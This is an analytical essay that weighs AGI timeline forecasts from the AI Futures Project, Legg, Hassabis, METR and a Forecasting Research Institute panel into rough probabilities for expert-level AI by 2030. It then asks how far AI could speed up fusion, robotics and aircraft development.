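The forecast from the AI Futures Project, a group known for its scenario *AI 2027*, comes from *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) and assumes that nobody deliberately slows AI development by much. Legg and Hassabis are co-founders of Google DeepMind. Legg's provisional figure comes from Digg's *Shane Legg gives "Minimal AGI" before 2028 a 65% shot* (November 2026), and Hassabis's comes from The Free Press Journal's *"It's Soon"* (October 2026). Hassabis has suggested testing whether an AI trained only on what people knew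 in 1911 could work out general relativity. Systems that merely do ordinary office work well would fail that test.

Legg's forecast has been unusually stable. In 2011 he gave even odds of human-level AI by 2028. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028* describes a later interview in which he still said 50%. He expected full AGI, which includes exceptional achievements such as new scientific theories, three to six years after minimal AGI. Hassabis now expects something like full AGI sooner than Legg does.

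The AI Futures Project, by contrast, has changed its mind quickly. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) moved the project's forecasts only slightly earlier. Then METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, estimated that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate, and guessed that AI caused roughly 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues convert this into a 1.7-times speed-up due to AI. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had given a less than 4% chance of such a large speed-up by November.

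They then extended several trends to estimate when AI would become a superhuman researcher. The trend in AI's "research taste", its skill at choosing which experiments to run, gives a date between July and September 2027. The trend in how many research tasks Anthropic has automated gives late 2027, and the trend in how much faster its staff say they work gives mid-2028. The group's main model, adjusted to fit METR's estimate, gives February 2027.

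The agreement between these methods is weaker evidence than it seems, because several of them rely on reports from the same company. METR also said that the true rate could be from 1.3 to 3 times the historical one. At the bottom of that range, AI would account for a speed-up of only about 1.2 times. The group published quickly and warns that its modelling may contain errors, but doubts that they would change the main conclusions.

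AI 2027's earlier predictions erred in both directions. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace in their scenario, and they later revised that figure to about 75%. But if METR is right, AI's effect on research was five months ahead of the scenario by November.

The best-supported dissent comes from a panel of experts and superforecasters run by the Forecasting Research Institute. *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (Lee, 2026) reports that the panel gave a median date of 2050 when surveyed in April and May 2026. It defined AGI as AI that outperforms the top 10% of experts at 90% of non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of a person. That standard is easier to meet in most respects than beating top experts at virtually everything, so the difference in definitions can't explain a gap of more than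 twenty years.

History supports the panel's caution, because people have been predicting human-level AI too early since the 1950s. The panel also set a definition and a cost limit in advance. Lee contrasts this with the *State of AI Report 2026*, which predicts "AGI 2027" without defining it. That report's previous ten predictions were easier to grade, and by its own count two were right, five partly right and three wrong.

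But the panel answered before METR's estimate, and similar groups have repeatedly underestimated AI. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and the public underestimated that progress the most. AI company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd's rule of thumb is that what they expected in six months took six to 18 months. Todd has some stake in the answer because he argued in 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility, but he also judged his own forecasts too slow.

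If Hassabis's two to three years were stretched in the same way, AGI would arrive between late 2028 and late 2035. Todd's rule comes from short-range forecasts, so it may not hold over years, but by that rule the end of 2030 is well within the plausible range even after allowing for optimism.

For AI that beats top experts at virtually all tasks, the AI Futures Project's figures suggest a probability of perhaps 80% by the end of 2030, and the panel's median of 2050 suggests perhaps 15%. Because forecasters like those on the panel have underestimated AI so often, the first figure gets twice the weight of the second, which gives (2 × 80 + 15) ÷ 3, or 58%. A deliberate slowdown would reduce this, so about 55% is reasonable. The probability of reaching Legg's easier threshold is higher, at about 85%. Routine paid use could follow within months, unless companies or governments hold the AI back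 for safety. The probability that expert-level AI is in routine use by the end of 2030 is therefore about 45%.

### Could AI bring the other dates forward?

AI is already speeding up mathematics and theoretical science. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) describes ten days in November 2026 in which AI systems helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, develop new proposals in fundamental physics and solve many problems in combinatorics. A 16-year-old solved some of the combinatorics problems with AI tools on her laptop. People still chose the questions and supplied the first strategies.

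Even with these results, every step in the earlier table is still required. METR's estimate is about progress in AI itself, so it doesn't show that anyone is building fusion plants or certifying aircraft faster.

How much AI could speed up a technology's development depends on how much of the remaining work is research. Suppose a fusion plant is ten years away, with four years of research and design followed by six of licensing, construction and testing. If AI made the first part ten times as fast, the plant would still be 6.4 years away. AI might also save time later, for example by finding a fault before anyone builds the part, but testing how neutrons damage a reactor wall would still require exposing the wall to neutrons over time.

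Humanoid robots and quantum computers have more to gain from AI than air taxis do, because software controls a robot's hands and helps correct a quantum computer's errors. Joby's engineers can use AI to prepare certification paperwork, but FAA pilots still have to test-fly the aircraft.
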